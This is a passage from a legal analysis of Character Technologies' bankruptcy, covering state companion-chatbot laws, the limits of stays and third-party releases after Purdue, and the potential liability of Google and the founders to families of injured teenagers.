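Some states also have laws for companion chatbots. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a protocol for conversations about suicide and to take certain precautions with users they know are minors. People injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. New York's law requires similar crisis protocols and lets the attorney general seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

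Both laws also require periodic reminders during long conversations, usually every three hours, though California requires them only for known minors. Bot Mutiny cites North Carolina's attorney general as saying that the app's 12 million current users spend an average of 120 minutes a day on it, so many would never see a second notice. A state that wanted stronger limits on use would need a new law, a court order or an agreement with the owner.

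A state can also regulate what the new owner does with old data. *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the states want any buyer to honor users' existing opt-outs. California's privacy law allows a company to transfer personal information in a bankruptcy sale, but the buyer must keep following that law. If the buyer plans to use the information in ways materially inconsistent with what users were promised, it must tell them first. State attorneys general can also enforce the federal rules on data from children under 13. If the buyer finds such a child's chats in an account registered to an adult, the sale order does not permit it to keep using them.

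If Disney used the licensed technology in its own chatbot, it would have to follow the same kinds of laws, and its duties would depend on that product. A state could not use the license to hold Disney responsible for how Smirks and Pangs runs Character.AI.

The states have good reason to ask for a sentence in both sale orders that preserves their power to enforce the law against the new owner or licensee. Bankruptcy judges often include one, and it would avoid a later dispute about how far the injunctions reach. It would add no obligation beyond existing law, so Smirks and Pangs would have little reason to withdraw.

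## Whether the bankruptcy can shield the other defendants

The buyers are probably protected from most claims over earlier harm, so families have more reason to pursue Google, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. None of them is bankrupt, so the automatic stay does not normally stop suits against them. A bankruptcy judge can sometimes pause these suits, but Character Technologies would have trouble justifying a pause while it is selling its business instead of reorganizing it. A Chapter 11 plan could not end the suits permanently without the families' consent.

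### Two ways to pause a suit

The stay itself occasionally covers a co-defendant. In *McCartney v. Integra National Bank North* (1997), a bank had lent money to a company whose owner guaranteed the loan and later went bankrupt. The Third Circuit held that the stay prevented the bank from pursuing the company for the unpaid balance, because the owner was the real target. The court said the stay can reach a co-defendant in "unusual circumstances", such as when the debtor and co-defendant are so closely tied that a judgment against one is in effect a judgment against the other, or when the debtor cannot reorganize unless the suit against the co-defendant stops.

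A debtor can also ask for an injunction under section 105(a) of the Bankruptcy Code. It normally has to file a separate lawsuit within the bankruptcy, called an adversary proceeding, against the plaintiffs whose suits it wants to stop. It must show that it is likely to succeed and that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. If it shows both, the judge also weighs the harm that delay would cause those plaintiffs and the public interest.

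Lawyers often call such an injunction an "extension" of the stay, but a debtor must still meet the injunction test. Paul, Weiss' *Restructuring & Debt Capital Solutions Group Bulletin* (2026) describes a ruling in the bankruptcy of Genesis Healthcare, a nursing-home operator. The bankruptcy judge had extended the stay to Genesis's affiliates and co-defendants facing injury suits. A federal district court in Texas threw out that order and sent the matter back, because a debtor must bring an adversary proceeding and the judge must make findings on all four parts of the test.

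### The court's power over a suit against Google

A bankruptcy court has limited power over a dispute between a family and Google because neither is the debtor. Under 28 U.S.C. section 1334(b), federal courts have bankruptcy jurisdiction over such a dispute only if it is at least "related to" the bankruptcy.

The Third Circuit explained that phrase in *Pacor v. Higgins* (1984). A man had sued Pacor, a distributor, over an illness he blamed on asbestos. Pacor wanted the manufacturer, Johns-Manville, to reimburse it for anything it had to pay, but Johns-Manville went bankrupt. The court asked whether the outcome of the man's suit could conceivably affect the bankruptcy estate. It held that the outcome could not, because a verdict against Pacor would not have bound Johns-Manville, and Pacor would have needed a second lawsuit to make the manufacturer pay.

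A family's suit against Google looks much like the suit against Pacor, unless Character Technologies has promised to reimburse Google. Even an alleged promise may not be enough to distinguish the two. In 2019, Johnson & Johnson asked the federal district court in Delaware to take over about 2,400 suits about its talc products, arguing that its bankrupt supplier, Imerys, owed it reimbursement and shared insurance with it. The judge refused, partly because Johnson & Johnson had not established an automatic right to be reimbursed.

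The Third Circuit held in *In re Combustion Engineering* (2004) that a bankruptcy court cannot use section 105(a) to gain power over a dispute it could not otherwise hear.

### Reimbursement and shared insurance

For these reasons, arguments about protecting a co-defendant usually depend on indemnity, a duty to reimburse someone for losses or legal costs. If Character Technologies had to reimburse Shazeer for everything a family won from him, a verdict against him would become a debt of the company. Shared insurance can have a similar effect. If one policy covers both the founders and the company, money the insurer spends defending the founders may leave less for claims against the company.

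This argument succeeded for a time in the bankruptcy of LTL Management, a subsidiary that Johnson & Johnson created to hold its talc debts. LTL had agreed to indemnify its parent. In 2022 a New Jersey bankruptcy judge relied on that agreement and on shared insurance, among other things, to halt tens of thousands of claims against Johnson & Johnson. The protection ended in 2023, after the Third Circuit ordered the bankruptcy dismissed because LTL was not in financial distress.

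Character Technologies probably owes its founders some kind of indemnity. It is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law allows a corporation to indemnify officers and directors who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. The corporation must reimburse the legal costs of an officer or director who wins. Start-ups commonly promise more than this minimum, including payment of legal bills during a case, but it is unclear what Character Technologies promised. If a court found that a founder acted in bad faith, he could lose his right to have the company cover a judgment.

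Google's position is harder to assess. Its 2024 deal with Character Technologies included a technology license, and such licenses often require one side to indemnify the other. It is unclear whether this one does, or which company it would protect. Without such a promise, Google might still seek contribution, a right under many states' laws to recover what a defendant paid beyond its own share of the blame. But Google would first have to prove Character Technologies' share, and Pacor's argument failed because it required that kind of extra step.

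### When the estate does not have to reimburse anyone

Even a valid duty to reimburse Google or a founder may cost the estate nothing. Section 502(e)(1)(B) of the Bankruptcy Code requires the judge to disallow a claim that meets three conditions:

- it asks for reimbursement or contribution
- the person making it is liable together with the debtor for someone else's claim
- it is still contingent when the judge rules on it.

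The rule keeps the estate from paying twice for one injury. Suppose a family files a $5 million claim against Character Technologies and also sues Google over the same injury. Google then files its own $5 million claim in the bankruptcy, in case it loses the family's lawsuit. As long as Google has paid nothing, the judge must disallow its claim if someone objects, and the estate pays only on the family's claim for that injury.

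If Google paid the family $2 million before the judge ruled, that part of its claim would no longer be contingent and the judge could allow it. But section 509(c) would put Google behind the family until the family had recovered its full $5 million. Legal bills that a founder has already paid are also a fixed amount, as is anything Google paid under the January settlements. The founder and Google could claim those payments if the company had agreed to cover them.

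The disallowance rule weakens the argument that suits against Google must stop to protect other creditors. In the earlier example, the estate had $25 million for creditors owed $75 million, and a family with a $5 million claim received $1.67 million. If the judge also allowed $25 million of reimbursement claims at the same rank, that family would receive $1.25 million. The rule would prevent most of that loss while the reimbursement claims were still contingent.

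### Why a permanent release needs consent

A third-party release would permanently end creditors' claims against Google and the founders. The Supreme Court restricted such releases in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024). Purdue's owners, the Sacklers, had agreed to contribute up to $6 billion to the company's bankruptcy plan. In return, the plan would have ended opioid claims against them, including claims by people who had not agreed to give them up.

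The Court rejected the plan by five votes to four. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves or offered nearly all their assets, yet they wanted protection similar to a discharge. The majority held that the Bankruptcy Code does not let a Chapter 11 plan give non-debtors that protection without the consent of the people whose claims it would end. Congress has made an exception for asbestos cases but not for chatbot cases.

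Character Technologies therefore could not use a liquidating plan to end a family's suit against Google without the family's consent, even if Google contributed a large sum and every other creditor voted for the plan. The company could still settle the estate's own claims against Google, and a family could agree to release Google in exchange for payment.

#### What counts as consent

The Supreme Court did not define consent in *Purdue*, so lower courts have to decide whether a creditor can consent by doing nothing. Many plans contain an opt-out release, which binds creditors unless they return a form rejecting it. Judge Shannon approved one in *In re Indianapolis Downs* (2013), even for creditors who had not voted. After *Purdue*, his Delaware colleague Judge Craig Goldblatt took a narrower view in *In re Smallhold* (2024). He was willing to bind creditors who voted on the plan and left the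 opt-out box blank, but not those who didn't vote.

A parent who voted for a plan in order to get a share of the company's money might overlook the opt-out box and give up a claim against Google worth far more. A parent who never opened the envelope would keep that claim under *Smallhold* but lose it under *Indianapolis Downs*. Neither decision binds Judge Shannon here, and he might reconsider his earlier approach after *Purdue*. If the release also covered an injured child, the parent may need a judge's approval to settle the child's claim. An opt-in release, which binds only people who sign it, would avoid most of these disputes.

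The company dropped a paragraph from its auction order that would have treated silence as consent to the sale. Because the paragraph covered only consent to the sale, it would not alone have released Google or the founders. But it could have helped the company argue that families who stayed silent had accepted whatever protections the final sale order contained.

The releases in the proposed Disney order do not appear to cover the two founders, who went back to Google, not to Disney (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). Families would still have reason to check the final wording, because a phrase such as "former officers" could extend the releases to more people.

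A plan might also be written to control which court interprets its releases. In a talc bankruptcy described on Mondaq, Judge Goldblatt declined to stop other courts from deciding what a plan covered. If Judge Shannon took the same approach, the judge in the California family's case could decide whether a release protected Google.

### The Parler case

Less than three weeks after the Supreme Court decided *Purdue*, Judge Goldblatt of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware considered what the decision meant for temporary pauses. The case, *In re Parlement Technologies, Inc* (2024), concerned the company that had run Parler, a conservative social media site. John Matze, the company's former chief executive, had sued it and several of its owners and former executives in Nevada in 2021, alleging that they had forced him out and taken his stake.

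The company filed for bankruptcy in April 2024. In June it asked the judge to pause Matze's suit against its former officers until 30 August, citing both section 105(a) and the automatic stay. The judge found that he had the power to consider the request because it arose under the Bankruptcy Code. He did not discuss *Pacor*, so a family could still raise that objection in another case.

A party seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show a good chance of winning a permanent one. After *Purdue*, a debtor can no longer get a permanent injunction for its co-defendants without the plaintiff's consent, which makes this first part of the test hard to meet. Goldblatt held that a debtor could instead show that pausing the lawsuits would help its bankruptcy succeed. For example, its managers might need a break from other litigation to reorganize the business, or the parties might need time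 to negotiate a settlement that the plaintiff would accept.

The company still lost. It presented no witnesses and few documents, and the judge rejected all four of its arguments. The table compares those arguments with Character Technologies' position.

| Parler's argument | Why the judge rejected it | Character Technologies' position |
|---|---|---|
| It had to indemnify the former officers | The promise was a standard one, and the company was only selling its assets and paying creditors | It is also selling its assets; its promises to the founders are unclear |
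| It could not afford to provide evidence for the suit | Such costs do not usually justify an injunction, and it offered no proof that this case was different | It has lost most of its staff, so it might find the work harder |
| The suit would distract its managers | None of its current managers was a defendant | The founders left in 2024 |
| Findings in the suit might later bind it | No trial was likely during the short pause it wanted | The California family sued only in August |

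The first row matters most for the families. The judge accepted that each dollar paid to the former officers would leave less for other creditors, but he held that this alone did not make a pause critical to the bankruptcy's success. A company trying to save its business might have a stronger argument if an indemnity debt would ruin its plans.

The judge was also suspicious of the company's argument about costs. The company's bankruptcy loan left no money to provide evidence for Matze's suit, but one of the two lenders was a defendant in that suit. The judge would not let a defendant help create the shortage of money that supposedly justified protecting it. The families could make the same objection if Google offered Character Technologies money on condition that their suits stopped.

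A Nevada jury found in October 2026 that Matze was owed $10.8 million for his stake, according to Law360's *Parler Ex-CEO Wins $11M Over Ouster From Social Media Site*. The pause would have lasted only a few weeks, so the Delaware ruling may not have affected the verdict.

### When judges have granted a pause

Other judges have agreed that *Purdue* still allows temporary protection. Faegre Drinker describes a second bankruptcy court that reached this conclusion in 2024, and the National Law Review describes a third. The judges disagree more about when a pause is justified and how long it should last.

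In September 2024, a bankruptcy judge in Buffalo refused to protect non-debtors in a case that was almost five years old, according to ABI. By contrast, after Purdue lost in the Supreme Court, the bankruptcy court kept extending its temporary injunction. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected Maryland's appeal against the extensions in *In re Purdue Pharma L.P.* Purdue still needed time to negotiate a new plan with a very large number of creditors, which is one of the reasons Goldblatt considered legitimate.

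In July 2026, a Texas bankruptcy judge paused more than 100 arbitrations and other cases for 120 days, according to Nicholson's *Bankruptcy Court Pauses 100-Plus FINRA Claims Against Inspired Healthcare Broker-Dealers*. Investors had brought the cases against Inspired Healthcare's former chief executive and the brokerage firms in its network, and about 90 of the claimants objected to the pause. The ruling would help Shazeer and De Freitas argue that former executives can qualify for protection. But the only open suits known to name them are the California family's and Kentucky's, and with so few cases it is harder to argue that litigation is overwhelming the bankruptcy.

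### CTN Holdings and suits after a sale

Character Technologies may soon be in a similar position to CTN Holdings (formerly Aspiration Partners), which went bankrupt in Delaware in March 2025. ElevenFlo's *CTN Holdings* explains that a lender bought the company's assets by giving up debt it was owed instead of paying cash. The case was then converted to Chapter 7, and the estate's legal claims were preserved for unsecured creditors.

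One of Aspiration's co-founders agreed in August 2025 to plead guilty to a $248 million fraud. The Chapter 7 trustee, Jami Nimeroff, tried to block the investors' suit in California, arguing that it could use up assets that all of Aspiration's creditors should share, Law360 reports.

A trustee with no business to run cannot easily argue that managers need time to reorganize it, so she has to show some other harm, such as the loss of insurance money or interference with claims that belong to the estate. Nimeroff asked for a preliminary injunction and a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure that lasts until the judge can hold a fuller hearing. Under the approach in *Parlement*, she would have had to satisfy the same four-part test.

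Judge Thomas Horan of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware issued his opinion in *In re CTN Holdings, Inc* (2026) on 30 June 2026, but it is unclear whether he granted the injunction. If he did, a trustee for Character Technologies could cite the case to support a pause even after the business is gone, whereas the families could cite it alongside *Parlement* if he refused.

*Joann Vendors' Suit To Remain In Del. Bankruptcy Court* (Sullivan, 2026) reports another Delaware ruling that month, in which a judge let suppliers of the bankrupt craft retailer Joann continue a lawsuit because the claims belonged to them rather than to Joann's estate. A family suing Google over Google's own part in a child's injury could make a similar argument.

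### Requests for protection in this case

No published account describes a request to protect Google or the founders from suits during Character Technologies' bankruptcy. Rijo lists the filings on the auction rules up to 4 November, including objections, replies and A.D.'s statement, but doesn't describe any of them as a request for that protection.

The company or a later trustee might still ask for a pause in the lawsuits against the other defendants after the sale, if the founders asked the company to pay their legal bills or the California suit produced expensive demands for records. Google and the founders could also ask for protection themselves, but they would have to show harm to the bankruptcy, not just the inconvenience of defending a lawsuit.

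If the company or a trustee brought an adversary proceeding against the California family, the family would need to respond in Delaware. It could challenge the court's power under *Pacor*, ask for proof of any indemnity or shared insurance, and ask the judge to limit the pause to a fixed period. If the family didn't respond, the judge might grant the injunction without hearing its side.

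## The claims against the founders and Google

Google could pay almost any verdict in full, whereas Character Technologies will probably pay a fraction of what it owes. But a family that sues Google or the founders must prove that the app injured a child and also connect each defendant's own conduct to that injury, because investors, suppliers and founders are not automatically liable for a company's wrongs. Kentucky, too, must prove what each founder did.

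### The 2024 deal

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025) gives a detailed history of Google's relationship with Character.AI. It is Judge Anne Conway's order, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, on the defendants' requests to dismiss Megan Garcia's case. A judge deciding such a request assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so the history is Garcia's version and no court has tested it.

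Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google encouraged them to stay and keep developing the technology, but they left in November 2021. Garcia alleged that they began work on their start-up while still at Google, and that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built" there.

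In May 2023 Google began supplying the company with cloud computing, including specialised processors, in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. On 2 August 2024 Character Technologies announced the $2.7 billion deal. Google received a non-exclusive license to the company's language model, rehired both founders and several key employees, and gave up the note. Harrison Dupré dates the departures to September 2024, so some people may have moved weeks after the announcement. Shazeer became a vice president at Google DeepMind and co-leader of its Gemini model, according to the technology outlet Futurism, and has since moved to OpenAI.

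Google did not buy the company, and a licensee does not normally take on the licensor's debts. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". A family could claim that the deal was really a merger, but Google did not take over the app. The bankruptcy estate would probably also own that claim under the Third Circuit's *Whittaker* decision, because the deal came before the bankruptcy.

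The estate might have its own claim to some of the $2.7 billion. It is unclear how much stayed in the company and how much went to shareholders. The deal falls outside the two-year limit in section 548 of the Bankruptcy Code, but section 544(b) lets an estate use state law, which often allows four years. A trustee would have to show, for example, that the company paid shareholders while insolvent or kept too little money to run its business. That would be difficult to prove because the company operated for two more years, and section 546(e) protects some payments for shares. It is also unclear whether the legal claims Disney is buying include any against Google or the founders.

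### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech and that users have a right to receive it. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights. The Supreme Court had similarly let a beer seller assert the rights of young male customers in *Craig v. Boren* (1976). But Conway was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech.

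The defendants had compared the chatbots to video-game characters and social media, both of which have some First Amendment protection. Conway said they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She relied on an opinion in a 2024 social media case in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides which posts to remove. The ruling left the defendants free to raise the argument again.

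The defendants also argued that the app was a service, so strict product liability could not apply. Conway treated it as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in a conversation. Design and content are hard to separate, since a design flaw in a chatbot harms a child through words. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design flaws.

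#### Google as a maker of a component

Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of a defective product. Florida law makes a component supplier liable if the component is defective and causes the injury. The supplier is also liable if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and the combination is defective and causes the injury.

Conway said the claim against Google could not rest only on Character.AI's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. She let it continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Matthew Bergman, Garcia's lawyer, called this part of the ruling "historic" in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

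#### Aiding and abetting

Garcia also accused Google of helping Character Technologies commit its wrongs. That claim requires proof that Character Technologies acted wrongfully, that Google actually knew about it and not just that it should have known, and that Google gave substantial help.

Conway pointed to Garcia's allegations that Google employees had studied the dangers of LaMDA to support the claim that Google had knowledge, and to the cloud services to support the claim that it helped. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies aided the terrorist group ISIS by providing services open to everyone. Garcia alleged that Google had instead tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs.

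#### The founders and the Florida court

Shazeer and De Freitas argued that a Florida court had no power over them. Garcia conceded that the usual grounds for jurisdiction did not apply and argued instead that the founders were the company's "alter egos". She would have to show that they dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this misuse injured her.

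Garcia's complaint never used the term "alter ego", and the founders had filed no evidence against the theory. Judge Conway refused to dismiss the founders from the case but said they could ask again after Garcia had had 90 days to gather evidence. That period ended on 18 August 2025. It is unclear whether they renewed the request before the case settled.

Conway therefore never made a final decision on jurisdiction over the founders. She also did not examine whether they had been personally negligent, because Garcia argued for jurisdiction by attributing the company's acts to them.

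#### The other claims

Garcia dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, at the hearing. The table covers the remaining claims that Conway discussed.

| Claim | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Continued | By releasing the app, the defendants created a foreseeable risk that they could control |
| Negligence per se | Continued | Neither side had properly argued whether the chats were simulated sexual activity under a Florida law protecting children under 16 |
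| Failure to warn | Continued | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers |
| Deceptive and unfair practices | Continued | She alleged that characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed it |
| Unjust enrichment | Continued | Her son supplied fees and personal data, and access to the app may not have been adequate payment for them |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, with no chance to amend | There was no physical contact, and the conduct was not directed at Garcia or in her presence |

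### Why the ruling binds no other court

A federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, even in the same district, as the Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011). Another family also cannot use the order to stop Google from contesting the same points, because that generally requires a final decision, and the January 2026 settlement ended Garcia's case before a trial or an appeal. Conway applied Florida law, while the judge in the open California suit may have to apply the law of California or of the child's home state.

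Other courts can still find the order persuasive. Conway cited a 2023 decision from the Northern District of California, where the family suit is pending. The judge in that case treated some functions of social media platforms as products. But Conway also cited a California state court's decision from the same year that Facebook was more like a service than a product.

### The case against Google

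Google's basic defense is that the two companies are separate. In ABC7 News' *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, a Google spokesperson said the company "did not create, design, or manage" the app "or any component part of it". A family would need evidence about the model, the computing, what Google knew and how it benefited to rebut this.

The evidence about the model would come mainly from code and engineering records. If the founders took code or a trained model with them, or Google later supplied either, Google's denial would be hard to defend. If they built a new model from published research, Conway's reasoning favors Google.

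Supplying computing power is a weaker basis for liability on its own. Google sells processing power to many companies, and a processor is not defective because a customer runs a harmful chatbot on it. The California Supreme Court held in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012) that a manufacturer is not liable for harm caused by another company's product unless its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it participated substantially in creating a harmful combination of the products. A family would need to show that Google's engineers helped build or adapt the chatbot.

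Knowledge may be the hardest part to prove. Law professor Eric Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that Conway could not consider evidence of what Google did to correct the problems after 2021, or of what Character.AI changed after the founders left Google. If Google believed that someone had dealt with the early concerns, it might not have had actual knowledge of a defect. Those concerns were also fairly general. Google employees worried that people would read too much meaning into a model's words, which is different from knowing that a particular app was hurting children.

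A family would therefore want later evidence, such as what Google learned when it investigated Character.AI before the 2024 deal. Google's app store also carried the app, which until about August 2024 was rated for ages 12 and up. Complaints to the store might show what Google knew.

The license is more useful as evidence of a close relationship than as a separate basis for payment. Garcia argued that Google had benefited from models trained on her son's data. Conway held that this benefit was too indirect for an unjust enrichment claim under Florida law, but let the claim continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had direct access to users' data. Google denied receiving any direct benefit from Garcia's son.

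#### Why the date of the injury matters

A family's evidence will depend on when the child used the app.

| Period | Google's alleged connection | The founders' connection |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 to April 2023 | Origin of the model | Ran the company and released the app |
| May 2023 to July 2024 | Origin of the model, cloud services and convertible note | Ran the company |
| After the deal of August 2024 | License, and perhaps cloud services | Had left or were leaving; earlier design choices only |

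Both children in the settled death cases died in the middle period, when the alleged connections to Google and the founders were strongest. A child injured in 2026 would have a harder case against them. By then Character Technologies was adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own large ones, so Google could argue that the app no longer contained any of its technology. The founders could argue that their successors had replaced the model and had two years to add safeguards.

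### The case against the founders

An officer is personally responsible for wrongs they commit or direct, but not just for holding the job. A California appeals court applied that rule in *PMC v. Kadisha* (2000). A family would therefore need evidence of particular decisions, such as a message in which a founder rejected an age check or ignored a warning about children.

The Kentucky Attorney General's allegations in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026) are the most detailed public account of the two men's roles. Shazeer was chief executive and, according to Kentucky, a majority shareholder. De Freitas was president. Kentucky alleges that both men wrote code and that Shazeer also controlled product safety, the interface and data collection.

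Some of Kentucky's evidence comes from Shazeer's interviews. In April 2023 Shazeer said that large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything", and that the founders wanted to launch Character.AI "as fast as we can". In an earlier podcast he compared the work to alchemy and said that the most fun part was to release something and let people use it however they wanted. These remarks show that he knew the output was unpredictable and chose to launch quickly, but not that he expected children to be hurt.

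The founders left Google seven months before an engineer claimed in June 2022 that LaMDA was sentient. This conflicts with Kentucky's argument that Google decided not to release LaMDA after that claim, and that the founders left despite knowing about those concerns. The stronger argument relies on Google's refusal in 2021 and on what the founders knew by the time they launched the app on 16 September 2022.

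The evidence about De Freitas is weaker. Kentucky says he helped create Meena, an earlier chatbot that Google also declined to release for safety reasons. But its paragraph on the court's jurisdiction over him attributes the injuries to "Shazeer's personal decisions", apparently because the drafters copied it from the section on Shazeer. Kentucky can correct the error, but it will still need evidence of what De Freitas decided.

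#### The founders' defenses

Both founders live in California, according to Kentucky. They therefore largely can't use the jurisdiction defense they raised in Florida in the California suit, since a state's courts normally have power over its residents.

The defense could still work in Kentucky. The state argues that the founders released the app nationwide knowing that Kentucky children would use it, and cites the company's business registration and paid subscriptions there. The founders can reply that a nationwide release did not target Kentucky specifically, and that the company's contacts with the state were not their own.

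Kentucky also alleges that the defendants were each other's alter egos, but that theory could bring the claim back before the bankruptcy court. Any creditor could make the same argument, so the Third Circuit might treat the claim as the estate's property, as it did in *Whittaker*. In *Ahcom v. Smeding* (2010), the Ninth Circuit let a creditor bring such a claim because California law did not give it to the estate. Delaware law may govern here, however, because Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation. A claim based on a founder's own acts avoids this problem.

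The founders may also rely on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from most liability for content that other people provide. Users wrote most of the characters, but Kentucky argues that the company's own model produces the replies. Conway did not discuss Section 230 in Garcia's case, but she noted the allegation that custom characters depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

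The founders left in 2024, which gives them another defense against some of Kentucky's claims. The state's data protection act took effect on 1 January 2026, and they can argue that they were no longer collecting data by then. They also have little to do with the parental controls and age limits that the company introduced in 2025. Kentucky has a more realistic chance of winning penalties from them for deceptive statements made between 2022 and 2024.

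Kentucky also wants the defendants to surrender their profits. It could argue that these include money the founders received from the Google deal. The founders could respond that the money came from Google, not from Kentucky consumers.

Shazeer's move to OpenAI could make a joint defense with Google harder. Google can stress that it refused to release the founders' chatbot, and the founders can point out that Google later supplied the computing power and paid for a license. The families would benefit if the defendants produced evidence against one another.

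### A trial without Character Technologies

A family can demand documents directly from Google and the founders, whether or not its requests for Character.AI's records succeed. The most useful documents would probably be Google's safety reviews of LaMDA, the cloud contract, the license and any investigation of Character.AI before the 2024 deal.

If the judge separates the claims against Character Technologies, the family would seek the company's records by subpoena, as it would from anyone who is not a party to the case. Even if the automatic stay did not block the subpoena, the company could object to the burden of producing the records, and the judge could make the family pay some of the cost.

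A jury may not see every document the families obtain. An internal email from Character Technologies counts as the company's own statement in a case against the company. The same email is hearsay against Google if a family uses it to prove that its contents are true. Business records are often an exception, but someone must certify how the company made and kept them, and it has few employees left to do that. A family could avoid the problem by using an email only to show that Google had received a warning. A founder's own messages are easier to use against that founder.

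#### Blaming the absent company

In what lawyers call the empty-chair defense, a defendant blames an absent company. The family would have trouble answering this defense, because to prove aiding and abetting, they must first show that Character Technologies did something wrong. They must then persuade the jury that Google deserves a large share of the blame.

How much a family can collect from the founders and Google if Character.AI cannot pay depends on state law. Under joint liability, a family can collect the full amount from any one defendant. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the family loses any share that a defendant cannot pay.

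Suppose a jury awards an injured child $5 million, with $1 million for treatment and lost earnings and $4 million for pain and suffering. It assigns 60 percent of the fault to Character Technologies, 25 percent to Google and 15 percent to the founders. The table shows how much the family could collect from Google and the founders together, ignoring legal limits on damages such as Colorado's.

| State law | General rule | From Google and the founders |
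|---|---|---|
| Florida | Each defendant pays its own share | $2 million |
| Colorado | Each pays its own share, unless they deliberately acted together | $2 million |
| Texas | Each pays its own share, unless it was more than 50 percent responsible | $2 million |
| New York | Joint for economic losses; a defendant at or below 50 percent usually pays only its share of pain and suffering | $2.6 million |
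| California, negligence | Joint for economic losses; each pays its own share of pain and suffering | $2.6 million |
| California, strict liability for one defective product | Joint for everything among companies in the same supply chain | Up to $5 million |

In Florida, the family could file a claim in the bankruptcy for the company's $3 million share. If the bankruptcy estate paid 33 cents on the dollar, the family would receive about $1 million more, for a total of $3 million.

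The last row shows why component liability matters. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a California appeals court held that a company in the supply chain of a defective product could not reduce what it owed by blaming another company in the same chain. If a jury found that Google had supplied a defective part of Character.AI, Google might have to pay the entire $5 million, even though the main manufacturer is bankrupt. A family that proved only negligence would collect far less.

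In California, an aiding-and-abetting claim might also prevent a defendant from limiting its liability for pain and suffering to its own share of the fault. The state's Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that an intentional wrongdoer cannot use the several-liability rule to do this. A family could argue that a defendant acted intentionally if it knowingly helped distribute a dangerous product.

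The defendants could also blame the parents or the child. In Florida, a plaintiff who is more than half at fault recovers nothing in most negligence cases filed since March 2023. The bankruptcy does not change that rule, but with the company absent, the parents and the child may be the only other people in court whom Google can blame.

### Google as a creditor

Google may also be one of Character Technologies' largest creditors, perhaps the largest, though it is unclear how much the company owes it, if anything. The company had to file a list of its 20 largest unsecured creditors with its bankruptcy petition, and that list should show any large debt to Google. Google gave up its convertible note in 2024, so any debt is more likely to come from unpaid cloud bills.

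A debt to Google would reduce what injured families receive. Suppose the estate has $25 million for unsecured creditors, who are owed $75 million in total, including $15 million owed to Google. Google would receive $5 million, and a family with a $5 million claim would receive $1.67 million. Without Google's claim, the family would receive $2.08 million.

Families could ask the judge to rank Google's claim behind theirs. Section 510(c) of the Bankruptcy Code allows this when a creditor's misconduct has harmed other creditors. In *In re Winstar Communications* (2009), the Third Circuit approved ranking Lucent's claim behind those of other creditors. Lucent had supplied and financed Winstar, a telecoms company, and pressured it to buy equipment it did not need. There is no public evidence that Google treated Character Technologies that way. Google's alleged part in harming children is a different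 kind of misconduct and might not be enough to justify ranking its claim lower.

As a creditor, Google would also gain influence over the bankruptcy. The United States Trustee could invite it to join the official committee, though Google would have to stay out of any investigation of the 2024 deal.

A large claim could also let Google stop its class from accepting a liquidating plan, because acceptance requires at least two thirds of the dollar amount voted. If $40 million of claims in the class were voted, including Google's $15 million, Google's vote would be enough to defeat the plan in that class. Google could use that power to seek a release from families willing to give one. The judge can disqualify a vote cast in bad faith.

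Google could also object to a family's proof of claim in the bankruptcy, arguing that the app did not injure the child, while defending itself against that child's lawsuit in California. If a court ruled against the family after a full hearing, Google might be able to use the finding in the lawsuit.

### Where the open cases stand

No ruling on the claims against Google or the founders has appeared in published accounts of the California suit. The plaintiff had until 11 November to serve the defendants with the complaint unless the judge allowed more time. Defendants who agree to accept a complaint without formal service have 60 days to respond, so the first motions to dismiss may not be filed until January 2027.

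In describing the complaint, Gibbs Mura emphasizes the app's human-like design and its effect on young users, which fits the distinction Conway drew between design and content. Google will probably ask the California judge to reject Conway's reasoning on components and on aiding and abetting. The founders are more likely to argue that the complaint does not identify what each of them personally did.

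Kentucky's suit against the founders also remains open, and no published report describes a decision on whether they must defend themselves there. To get money from Google, Kentucky would have to add Google to the suit or file a new one, and prove that Google itself broke Kentucky law.
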